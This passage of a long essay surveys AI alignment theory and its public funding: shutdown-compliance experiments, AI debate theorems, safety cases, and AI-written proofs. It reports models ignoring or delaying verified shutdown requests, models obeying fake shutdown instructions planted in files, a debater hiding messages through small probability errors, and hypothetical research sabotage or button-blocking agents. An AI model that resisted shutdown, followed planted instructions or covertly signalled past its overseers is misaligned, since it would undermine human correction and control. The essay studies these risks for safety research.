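In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, (2026) tested a wider range of situations. They took records of AI agents working on programming tasks, inserted a shutdown request, and asked a model to continue from there. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. In 63,000 trials with seven models, the models did not comply in 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, both sets of programming tasks, and in 1.4% on recorded sessions with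 real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

The signature check made a large difference. Without it, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5%. Claude Fable 5's rate rose from 0% with the check to 23% without it, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better without it on these tasks. In the trials without the check, most of the models that failed to comply kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

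A model can also be too ready to stop. Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests and Grok 4.6 for 15, but Fable 5 stopped for only one and Qwen for none. A model that can't tell who is asking risks either ignoring its operator or obeying an impostor. The theorems don't address this problem because they assume that only authorized people press the shutdown button.

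Doubts about authority don't explain every failure. In the developer sessions, about 61% of noncompliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the signature was valid. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". Another common reason models gave was that the task came first. Russell's example of the coffee-fetching machine would lead one to expect this behaviour, though Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be its real motive.

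These experiments provide little evidence about whether the theorems' assumptions hold. Thornley's agent has stable preferences over whole histories, and it tampers with the button because it foresees how its actions will affect the probability of shutdown. A language model that types one more command after being asked to stop may have no view about its future. Even frequent resistance wouldn't show that models meet Thornley's conditions, because confusion about instructions could produce the same behaviour. Nor would near-total compliance refute the theorem, which doesn't apply to agents that break its conditions or prefer to stop when someone asks.

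The experiments are more useful as evidence about current risk, and better for that purpose than any theorem. They show that resistance occurs, is usually uncommon when requests are clear and verifiable, and varies widely with the model and the setting. It also depends on how the request is worded. In the developer sessions, 2.7% of responses to a plain request to stop did not comply, compared with 0.3% when the request said that the task had been cancelled. This variation is a reason to doubt that a simple preference about shutdown explains the behaviour, although an agent with fixed preferences could respond differently if it inferred different things from the two messages.

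Researchers could test the assumptions by asking a model to choose between a short run with a good result and a long run with a poor one, then slightly improving one option and checking whether its choice changes consistently. They could also require the model to give something up to lower the probability of a shutdown, and measure how much it will give up. If a capable model chose consistently and gave up more when the long run was worth more, Thornley's theorems would describe it fairly well, and designers would have good reason to look for a condition it could safely violate.

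## Debate theorems and the public funding of complexity theory

People can correct an AI system only if they can tell when it is wrong, which is hard when its work is too complicated to check. AI debate is one proposed solution. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. Since 2018, theorists have proved results about debate, found that a key assumption fails in practice, and changed the model in response. The British government has based part of its alignment funding on this work.

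### The theorem of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases its method on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper compares debate to Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score once two strong players have finished the game. Similarly, the right answer to a question may depend on an enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments, but the judge follows only the one path that the debaters choose.

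To find out how far this could extend a judge's reach, they used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. The theorem is:

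For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debaters, making polynomially many statements, reach the right answer.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are seven primes below 16. There are actually six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The judge checks that 4 + 3 = 7. Bob disputes the second half.
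2. Alice says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes 12 to 15.
3. Alice says there is one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes 14 to 15.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15.
5. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves is wrong too, so Bob always has something to dispute. Each step halves the range, so a claim about all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰ of them) takes only 100 steps. The judge only has to do addition and test one number.

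The theorem is correct, and its two-sentence proof relies on a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a game in which two players alternate moves and a fast rule decides who won. Complexity theorists had little reason to be surprised, because Chandra and others had studied arguments between players with unlimited computing power in 1981. The new idea was to apply this mathematics to training AI.

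Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only" and added a small experiment. Two agents argued about which digit an image showed, each revealing a few of its pixels to a simple classifier that acted as judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The proof depends on Bob knowing which half of the range has the wrong count. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, he would have to count the primes himself. He can do this because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

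### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later give it whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has continued.

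Researchers could not stop one trick, which they called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater starts with a false answer and looks for a related subclaim that sounds natural, supports the answer, and has about an even chance of being true. The debater then defends that subclaim in the same way, and repeats the process until the argument is long and contains a few false steps that neither side knows how to find.

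Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it isn't prime but don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who says it has no prime factors can pick a dividing point and claim there are none below it and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without information about the factors.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge. But in the physics debates, they could not find a reliable difference between obfuscated arguments and honest ones. The judge can't distrust every argument that might contain a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can claim that a long honest argument might contain one too. Checking steps at random helps little. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, checking 100 steps finds it only 10% of the time.

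Theorists had already suspected that debate might fail when the debaters' computing power is limited. The experiments added evidence that people can often construct such cases in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA, roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers. Theorists believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

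### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step. An honest Bob can win with only enough time to go through the steps, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The amount of human judgement doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

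The design needs a second debater because human judgement has no exact definition. A 1992 theorem shows that one powerful but untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer in PSPACE. But its method needs the full code of the computation, and the theorem can fail when the computation uses a black box, which gives answers without showing how it reached them. Human judgement is such a black box, and competition between two debaters still works with it.

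People also disagree, so a second theorem represents each human judgement as a probability. For example, a debater might predict that 75% of raters would call a study flawed. This theorem assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, which means that if every human probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

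The number of opinions the judge must collect doesn't grow, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires 192 × 150² × log 100 opinions on the disputed step, or about 20 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of this theorem with different constants in the proof assistant Lean, mainly to learn the software. The Lean proof is strong evidence that the theorem is correct, but it doesn't make the protocol practical.

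The main drawback of the design is that Alice must write out an argument that a person could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. A programmer might see quickly that a program works, but documenting the reason for every line would take far longer. If Alice breaks the problem into parts and expands only a few, as in the prime-counting debate, obfuscated arguments become possible again.

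### Betting on subclaims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that follow a single path but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong.

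Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help her if she can't find it either.

The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels in the debate, ρ a measure of how fragile the argument is, and η a margin of error.

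- If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim herself, and has an argument with fragility at most ρ, then on nearly all questions her expected score is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever Alice does, there is a Bob who holds her average score to at most (the probability that she is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, and whose computing power exceeds hers by a limited factor.

If η is small enough, Alice can therefore reach the honest score only by being right nearly all the time, and trainers can use her score to tell whether training has worked.

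An argument has fragility ρ if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. The claim that most studies show this has ρ = 4, because at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A chain of 20 steps that must all be true has ρ = 20, since 20 separate risks of 5% can add up to a 100% chance that at least one step is wrong. If Alice has only fragile arguments, she loses even when she is right. This makes the protocol less useful, but it doesn't reward false answers.

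The limited factor can still be enormous. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, the honest score is about one in 4 million. The bound on Bob's size grows with 1/η², which is more than 17 trillion because η must be smaller than the honest score. The bound also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level, and this factor is about a billion when q = 10. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained Bob might need much less. But the theorem guarantees savings over writing out the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, and ρ equals q if every subclaim is essential.

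The first version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability, the absence of this fragility, using the probability of each subclaim given the answers to others. The correct version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. UK AISI had already asked in its list of open problems whether the original definition was the right one.

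### New results in 2026

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a stronger version of the original theorem. It shows that for problems in PSPACE, the number of bits of a debate the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of bits. This matters because human judges have limited time, though the theorem still concerns ideal debaters.

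In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theorists studied debaters who already know how the judge decides, while debaters in training have to learn this from verdicts. They construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also doubt that PSPACE is the right comparison, because they think an AI is more likely to surpass people by learning facts about the world than by solving the hardest computational problems.

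Their result on fallible judges is more worrying. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, 100 wrong labels need cause only about 100 mistakes, plus a smaller number that depends on the task. In some debate cases, a learner that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes a number proportional to d × k when the judge gives k wrong verdicts. If d is 20, 100 wrong verdicts could cause 2,000 mistakes, up to a constant factor. Typical cases may be better, but no guarantee that covers all cases can improve on this rate.

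Even a debate that reaches a perfect verdict may let a debater convey information unrelated to the question. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) examined the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities. The judge overlooks small errors, up to 1/600 when K = 1. Alice can therefore report 70.1% when the truth is 70%, and encode a message in whether she errs up or down. The amount of information she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while she keeps winning honestly. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist across rounds, which limits this strategy but doesn't rule out others.

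*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) adds an impossibility theorem about privacy. The theorem rules out a general way of hiding the evidence for an answer from the opponent and the judge in debates that rely on a black box and where an honest opponent needs only limited computing power. This could matter to a company that wants outsiders to check a system without seeing its secrets.

### Debate between language models

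Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), three studies from 2023 and 2024 found judges less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the first study, by Julian Michael and colleagues, human judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Many consultancy errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

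Debate helped most clearly in experiments where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) noted in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that the benefit had not carried over to experiments where the debaters had little or no such advantage. The results are therefore weak evidence about the theorems, which give the debaters an advantage over the judge in computing power rather than information.

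*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested a situation closer to the one in the theorems, in which a weaker model judges a stronger model's answers, and found that debate helps the judge. It also describes a 2025 study of four games between an overseer and a stronger system. For a given gap in ability, overseers succeeded most often at debate, but in every game they succeeded less often as the other system grew stronger.

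### Where the proofs stop in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues asked what a developer would need besides a debate theorem. They answered with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their hypothetical system does AI research in an offline data centre. It works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and then sends out a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the system sabotages the research.

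The argument's four main claims are that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, that a system that plays well is nearly always right, that continued training keeps it nearly always right during use, and that a small number of errors can't cause a disaster. Evidence is planned for some of these steps.

| Step | Planned evidence | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game well | A proof | Expected from prover-estimator debate |
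| Training will find such debaters | Results about much simpler games | Weak |
| The debaters don't hold back good arguments during training | A guarantee that training has explored enough | No robust method known |
| One debate gives almost the same answer as exploring every argument | A proof | Expected from prover-estimator debate |
| Small errors don't change that answer | Left blank | None |
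| Human judges aren't systematically wrong | Trial debates, for instance in mathematics | Much more work needed |
| A few errors can't amount to sabotage | Analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation | Depends on the offline data centre |

Proofs about debate support only two of these steps. They cover what happens if the debaters play nearly as well as possible, but not whether training produces such debaters. A system might deliberately avoid an argument that would win, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues had no reliable way to rule this out and did not think a strong safety case was yet possible.

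The guarantee also applies to averages. An agent that errs on average once in 1,000 actions could make 100 errors in 100,000, and if it chose when to make them, it could save them all for one important project. The sketch therefore needs frequent retraining, resets and a setting where sabotage takes many separate errors. The sketch doesn't cover a system that could cause a disaster with one action.

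*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from the practice of established safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI safety cases mostly justify using a system developers have already built. The debate sketch is partly an exception because it prescribes a training method. So far, the most practical use of the sketch has been to identify missing research.

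### The Alignment Project

UK AISI turns gaps in such arguments into problems for established fields and funds outside researchers to solve them. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), a talk by a member of its alignment team, describes a plan to judge the solutions by both proofs and experiments.

UK AISI's main fund for this work, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million and grew to £27 million by February 2026. The institute received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 before choosing the first 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. When the UK government announced the awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, UK AISI planned to open a second round in the summer. UK AISI now says in *The Alignment Project*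 that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

The call also covered experimental work, but it listed fields from the most theoretical to the most empirical. ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project* reproduces the list, which starts with information theory and cryptography, then complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. One of the first grants went to economists at Yale and MIT, who are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

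The institute published specific problems in complexity theory, with a paragraph on why each group matters for safety. One group concerns how to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent, since an AI could make a claim look well supported by offering many pieces that share one source. Another concerns tasks with many acceptable solutions, where an AI could pick one that serves a hidden purpose. Holland and colleagues later showed that this can happen within a debate.

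The institute therefore makes much of the case for relevance itself. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks applicants to explain in at most 500 words what problem they would solve, why it matters for the fund's priorities and what would be new about their work. They must also list deliverables with dates. The assessors look for "pathways for impact", such as how the findings will reach people who can use them. Shortlisted applicants spend about four weeks improving their proposal with a sponsor from the fund, and a panel that excludes the sponsor then assesses it. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones.

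This approach differs from Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, which graded finished papers. The approach lets a complexity theorist contribute without first forming an opinion about AI risk, and it states each problem's purpose before anyone proves anything. But many problems can depend on the same questionable assumption. If training never produces debaters who play nearly optimally, many correct solutions could lose most of their value at once.

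Whoever chooses the problems therefore has a lot of influence. UK AISI acknowledges that many of its questions concern debate and similar methods because its own teams and collaborators have worked on those methods, and says that this doesn't make the questions more important than others. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the debate papers of 2018, 2023 and 2025, and worked on the 2025 paper and the safety case while at the institute. He understands the theory unusually well, but a funder would also want the opinion of someone who hadn't helped to create it.

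### Conjectures as milestones

Other funders have asked for theory in different ways. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research offered about $40 million across 21 areas. Most were experimental, but a few included theory, such as work on which solutions training tends to favour. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists research questions but also accepts other proposals that advance the same scientific aims.

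Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Alignment Project's backers, gave proofs a more central role in its Safeguarded AI programme. In the planned system, an AI controlling, say, an electricity grid would have to prove that its actions keep the grid within agreed limits, and software would check the proof. Such a proof applies to a mathematical model of the grid, so engineers still have to establish that the model is accurate. ARIA organised the programme around building such a system, and Coefficient Giving organised its call by research area, so neither measured success by one particular theorem.

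The existing proof that a suitable Bob exists in prover-estimator debate uses an exponential-time method. UK AISI wrote that exponential time is probably necessary and asked researchers to prove this or find a counterexample, so later readers can compare the result with what the institute expected. It also asked for a proof of a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded. Both problems are research targets, but payments depend on the milestones agreed for each project.

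ARC's "computational no-coincidence conjecture", which Eric Neyman published in 2025, makes precise the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. It concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of the same length so that no two inputs share an output. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each of these has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should. If none did, that would be an outrageous coincidence unless something about the circuit's structure explained it.

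The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts at least one reasonably short explanation for each circuit with this coincidence, but accepts no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. The explanation doesn't have to be a complete proof, because the program may accept a few circuits that lack the coincidence.

ARC wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks in a similar way. If a network never does something disastrous in a huge range of situations, an explanation of why could show whether it is likely to stay safe in untested situations. The conjecture suggests that such explanations exist, but it concerns random circuits, not trained networks. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the explanations in a reasonable time.

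The conjecture has an advantage as a milestone because nobody can change the target after seeing the result. But success would be much easier to recognise than failure. Given an input that breaks the pattern, it is easy to check that a circuit lacks the coincidence. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could also confirm that no such input exists, and the conjecture would be true. Disproving it unconditionally would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which is the most famous open conjecture in computer science. Researchers could still cast serious doubt on ARC's conjecture by showing that it conflicts with assumptions most theorists accept. Without such evidence, a funder who had seen years pass without a proof would have to judge whether the conjecture is false or merely hard to prove.

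## What a proof tells a funder when AI can write it

Hard conjectures used to stay open for years because the few people with the skill to attack them had limited time. In 2026 AI systems removed much of that limit. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) described how OpenAI released 372 results on a single day in October, hardly any of which people had yet understood. Seven weeks later, his *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known conjecture about prime numbers, "already feels like last week's news".

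### What difficulty used to show

A funder could once infer from a difficult proof that a group had rare skill, and that people with this skill thought the question worth years of their time. The reviewer of MIRI's HOL paper believed only about 20 people could have started such a project. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls spending a couple of years of graduate school on a topic on which OpenAI produced results in the summer of 2026. The topic had led to some of the work he is proudest of.

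The difficulty of a proof was always better evidence about the researchers' ability than about their agenda. Able people choose problems for many reasons, including elegance, and Yudkowsky even took a hard proof as a sign of confusion. But a funder who pays for future work has good reason to care how able the researchers are.

Once a model can supply the proof, the theorem is much weaker evidence of that ability, and weaker evidence about the agenda too. Suppose a funder initially gives the agenda a 10% chance of being fruitful. If a fruitful and an unfruitful agenda would each produce the theorem with probability 0.95, the odds rule leaves that estimate unchanged. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, the theorem raises the estimate only to 10.4%, while the lack of one would lower it to about 2%. A funder may therefore learn more by asking a group which theorems it hoped for but its AI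 systems failed to prove.

### Two proofs from November 2026

In a 2009 paper, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis studied polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. They conjectured that any such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one variable with a noticeable influence on its value, however many variables there are. They also proved that if the conjecture is true, then on most inputs a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs. The ordinary computer could imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, then the next, until the remaining bits hardly mattered.

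PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced the proof on 6 November. PSI (Physical Superintelligence) is a startup whose research system ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. An attempted proof in 2019 had turned out to be wrong. Aaronson says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he believed this one before he understood it, because Lean had certified it and other experts had read and understood it.

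Later that month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. An algorithm runs in linear time if its running time is proportional to the size of the network. Researchers already had one algorithm that came extremely close to linear time and another that achieved it using random choices. Removing the randomness had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it. Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas came entirely from an OpenAI model, 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked the proof carefully and made it simpler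 and clearer.

Neither theorem shows that the people who announced it could have found the proof themselves. Khanna, Putterman and Song showed that they could verify and explain a proof, and PSI showed that it could get one from a model few others could use. Aaronson did not know how much PSI's own system had added. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) asks whether universities will end up rewarding good prompting and access to the more expensive models, and a grantmaker comparing two small nonprofits faces the same problem.

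AI-written proofs weaken difficulty as evidence of progress more than they weaken surprise, because how surprising a theorem is doesn't depend on who or what proves it. The Aaronson-Ambainis result was unsurprising because it ruled out a kind of quantum speedup that most experts already doubted. By contrast, OpenAI proved in November that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that it was 2.

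He also provides a rare record of how little major theorems changed one expert's confidence. His confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger version of the same claim, then rose to 96% when they proved an algebraic analogue of the claim that P and NP differ. A funder could record similar figures before a grant starts and note which theorems would change them.

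### What keeps its value

People posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and explained why it mattered 17 years before a machine proved it. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is partly similar. If an AI system proved it tomorrow, a funder would know what ARC had wanted it for, but would still have to judge its relevance to trained networks.

The date of a conjecture matters more than it used to. A group with a capable model can test a hundred statements in private, then pick the ones it already knows how to prove and publish them as bold conjectures. A conjecture is a real prediction only if the group published it before looking for the answer. The group should also keep failed conjectures on its published list.

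A correct proof also doesn't prevent bad arguments about its relevance. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem doesn't imply this. It covers yes-or-no questions about random inputs, so it doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, which exploits a repeating pattern. Aaronson could correct the error at once because quantum computing researchers agree on precise definitions of what it means for one machine to outperform another. Alignment researchers have no such agreed definition of corrigibility.

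Mathematicians are beginning to shift credit in the same direction. Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) brought 32 of them together in October. The *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving less weight to being first to prove a result, especially where AI tools can find the argument with little work. It recommends that departments credit new questions and conjectures, clear exposition, and the expertise that people gain from partial results, even when an AI system later goes further. For example, four researchers proved a special case of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in August 2026. PSI's theorem overtook theirs within three months, but they were then among the few people equipped to read the new proof, and they wrote an exposition of it, so a funder who had paid for the special case would still have got something useful.

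### What a proof assistant can certify

Machine checking would have helped with several theorems in alignment. In 2016 an outside reviewer could not confirm the main proof in MIRI's *Asymptotic Convergence*, and the first version of the prover-estimator debate theorem was false. Formalising either proof would probably have stalled at the faulty step. Alignment theorists have used proof assistants, with HOL4 for Fallenstein and Kumar's work and Lean for a theorem about doubly-efficient debate.

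But a proof assistant checks only whether the formal statement has been proved, not whether that statement expresses what was meant. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If an AI system translates this into formal language without excluding zero, it can produce a certified proof that appears to refute the theorem, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

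A formal definition of "corrigible" can fail in a similar way. Take the cleaner with a stop button, and define it as corrigible if the following statement is true:

For every state s that the cleaner can reach, if the button is down in s, the cleaner's next action is "stop".

Suppose the cleaner begins every day by fitting a steel lid over its button. It never reaches a state in which the button is down, so the statement is true and Lean will accept a very short proof. Deleting the words "that the cleaner can reach" doesn't help, because the cleaner can be programmed to stop whenever the button is down and still fit the lid first. If the statement also banned lids, the cleaner could hide under the sofa instead. In each case the theorem is correct, but the cleaner still breaks Soares and colleagues' condition that an agent should not try to prevent a press.

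Formal definitions of "power" have the same weakness, since a checker would accept both Turner's theorem and Thorstad's Dreamland reversal of it.

Mistranslations also occur in practice. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean library for the mathematics of machine learning in which three wrongly formalised statements survived several rounds of checking by AI. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing more drastic rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false. The paper recommends that people review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it, and treat repeated failure to prove a statement as a reason to re-examine it.

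The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that parts of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow do not match the Lean version. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), they treat this mismatch as a separate question from whether the written proof is correct. They also argue that no automatic translator can always determine when it should decline to translate.

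People have to check only the formal statement and its definitions, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes are usually far shorter than the proof. A funder's adviser could therefore ignore a million lines of Lean and spend an afternoon on two pages of definitions. Checking definitions is harder in alignment than in number theory, though. Every mathematician knows that Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive integers, so a reader would notice if the formal statement allowed zero, but deciding what "corrigible" should mean is a large part of the research.

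### Rules from theoretical computer science

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference, has had to decide what to do about authors who can solve an important problem without understanding it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* presents the rules for its 2027 meeting as experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names, and the organisers post them publicly.
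- An author must explain the work in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may all use language models, and should disclose how.

The previous two meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely for 2027, or many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions. Limiting how many papers each author can submit does little to hold down the total when the number of authors is growing.

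Fortnow quotes and endorses a similar proposal for university hiring from a group of theory faculty. The group suggests that committees consider any number of works from before July 2026, but at most three from then onwards, chosen by the candidate. It also wants committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

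Grantmakers could adopt the limit of three works almost unchanged. It removes the reward for volume and makes applicants show which results they think matter. The blackboard test would be even more useful if the questions go beyond the proof. An adviser could ask someone who relies on Turner's theorem what happens if shutdown is four states instead of one, or someone with a debate theorem what happens if one debater never learns to play well. An applicant who only prompted a model for the proof would probably struggle, and so might one who wrote every line but never thought about real systems.

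The test takes a manageable amount of time if it comes late in the selection process. An hour with each of the 101 applicants on UK AISI's first shortlist would take about 13 working days. If all 800 or so original applicants sent a video of 20 to 30 minutes, as STOC requires, the total would be roughly 270 to 400 hours. STOC doesn't oblige reviewers to watch the videos, but its *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Fortnow worries in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that judging papers by video will hurt people whose first language isn't English, and a funder that used talks would need to guard against this too.

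Public submission suits finished theorems better than grant proposals. STOC's reasons for public submission include discouraging half-finished drafts and letting reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. A grant proposal consists largely of questions the applicant hasn't answered yet, so if a funder posted it, anyone with a strong model could immediately try to answer them.

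Requiring researchers to disclose AI use is the weakest rule for a funder to copy on its own. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, wonders what use the information is if it doesn't affect whether a paper is accepted. If disclosure does affect acceptance, Fortnow expects people to word theirs carefully, perhaps misleadingly. A funder can use the information, though, because a group whose proofs come from a model may need money for computing and for people who can read the output, and less for people who prove theorems. Recommendation letters are no easy substitute for disclosure, since Fortnow suspects that AI now writes many of them.

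All these measures test whether applicants understand their own work, so a funder would still have to assess its relevance separately. Machine checking may free some time for this. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (January 2025) predicted that referees would spend less time on proofs and more on whether the model and the theorem deserved publication.

### The case that cheap proofs make theory more valuable

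Theory could also become more valuable when AI makes proofs easier to produce. An AI system proved a conjecture that Moshkovitz had worked towards for much of her career. She found the paper almost unreadable, but in messages that Aaronson published, she imagined a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas, because AI could help check those ideas and carry them out.

Alignment theorists have plenty of ideas to check. Soares and colleagues listed five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button, which give 26 combinations of two or more. A theorist might want to know which combinations are possible in each of ten models of the agent and its button, and those 260 questions could occupy a person for years. An AI system that answered most of them in a week, each with a proof or a counterexample, would show which conditions really conflict. It could also test definitions by searching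 for a badly behaved machine that satisfies them, and would presumably find the steel lid quickly. If Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt were right that the hard part is finding the right concepts, this would speed up the most important work.

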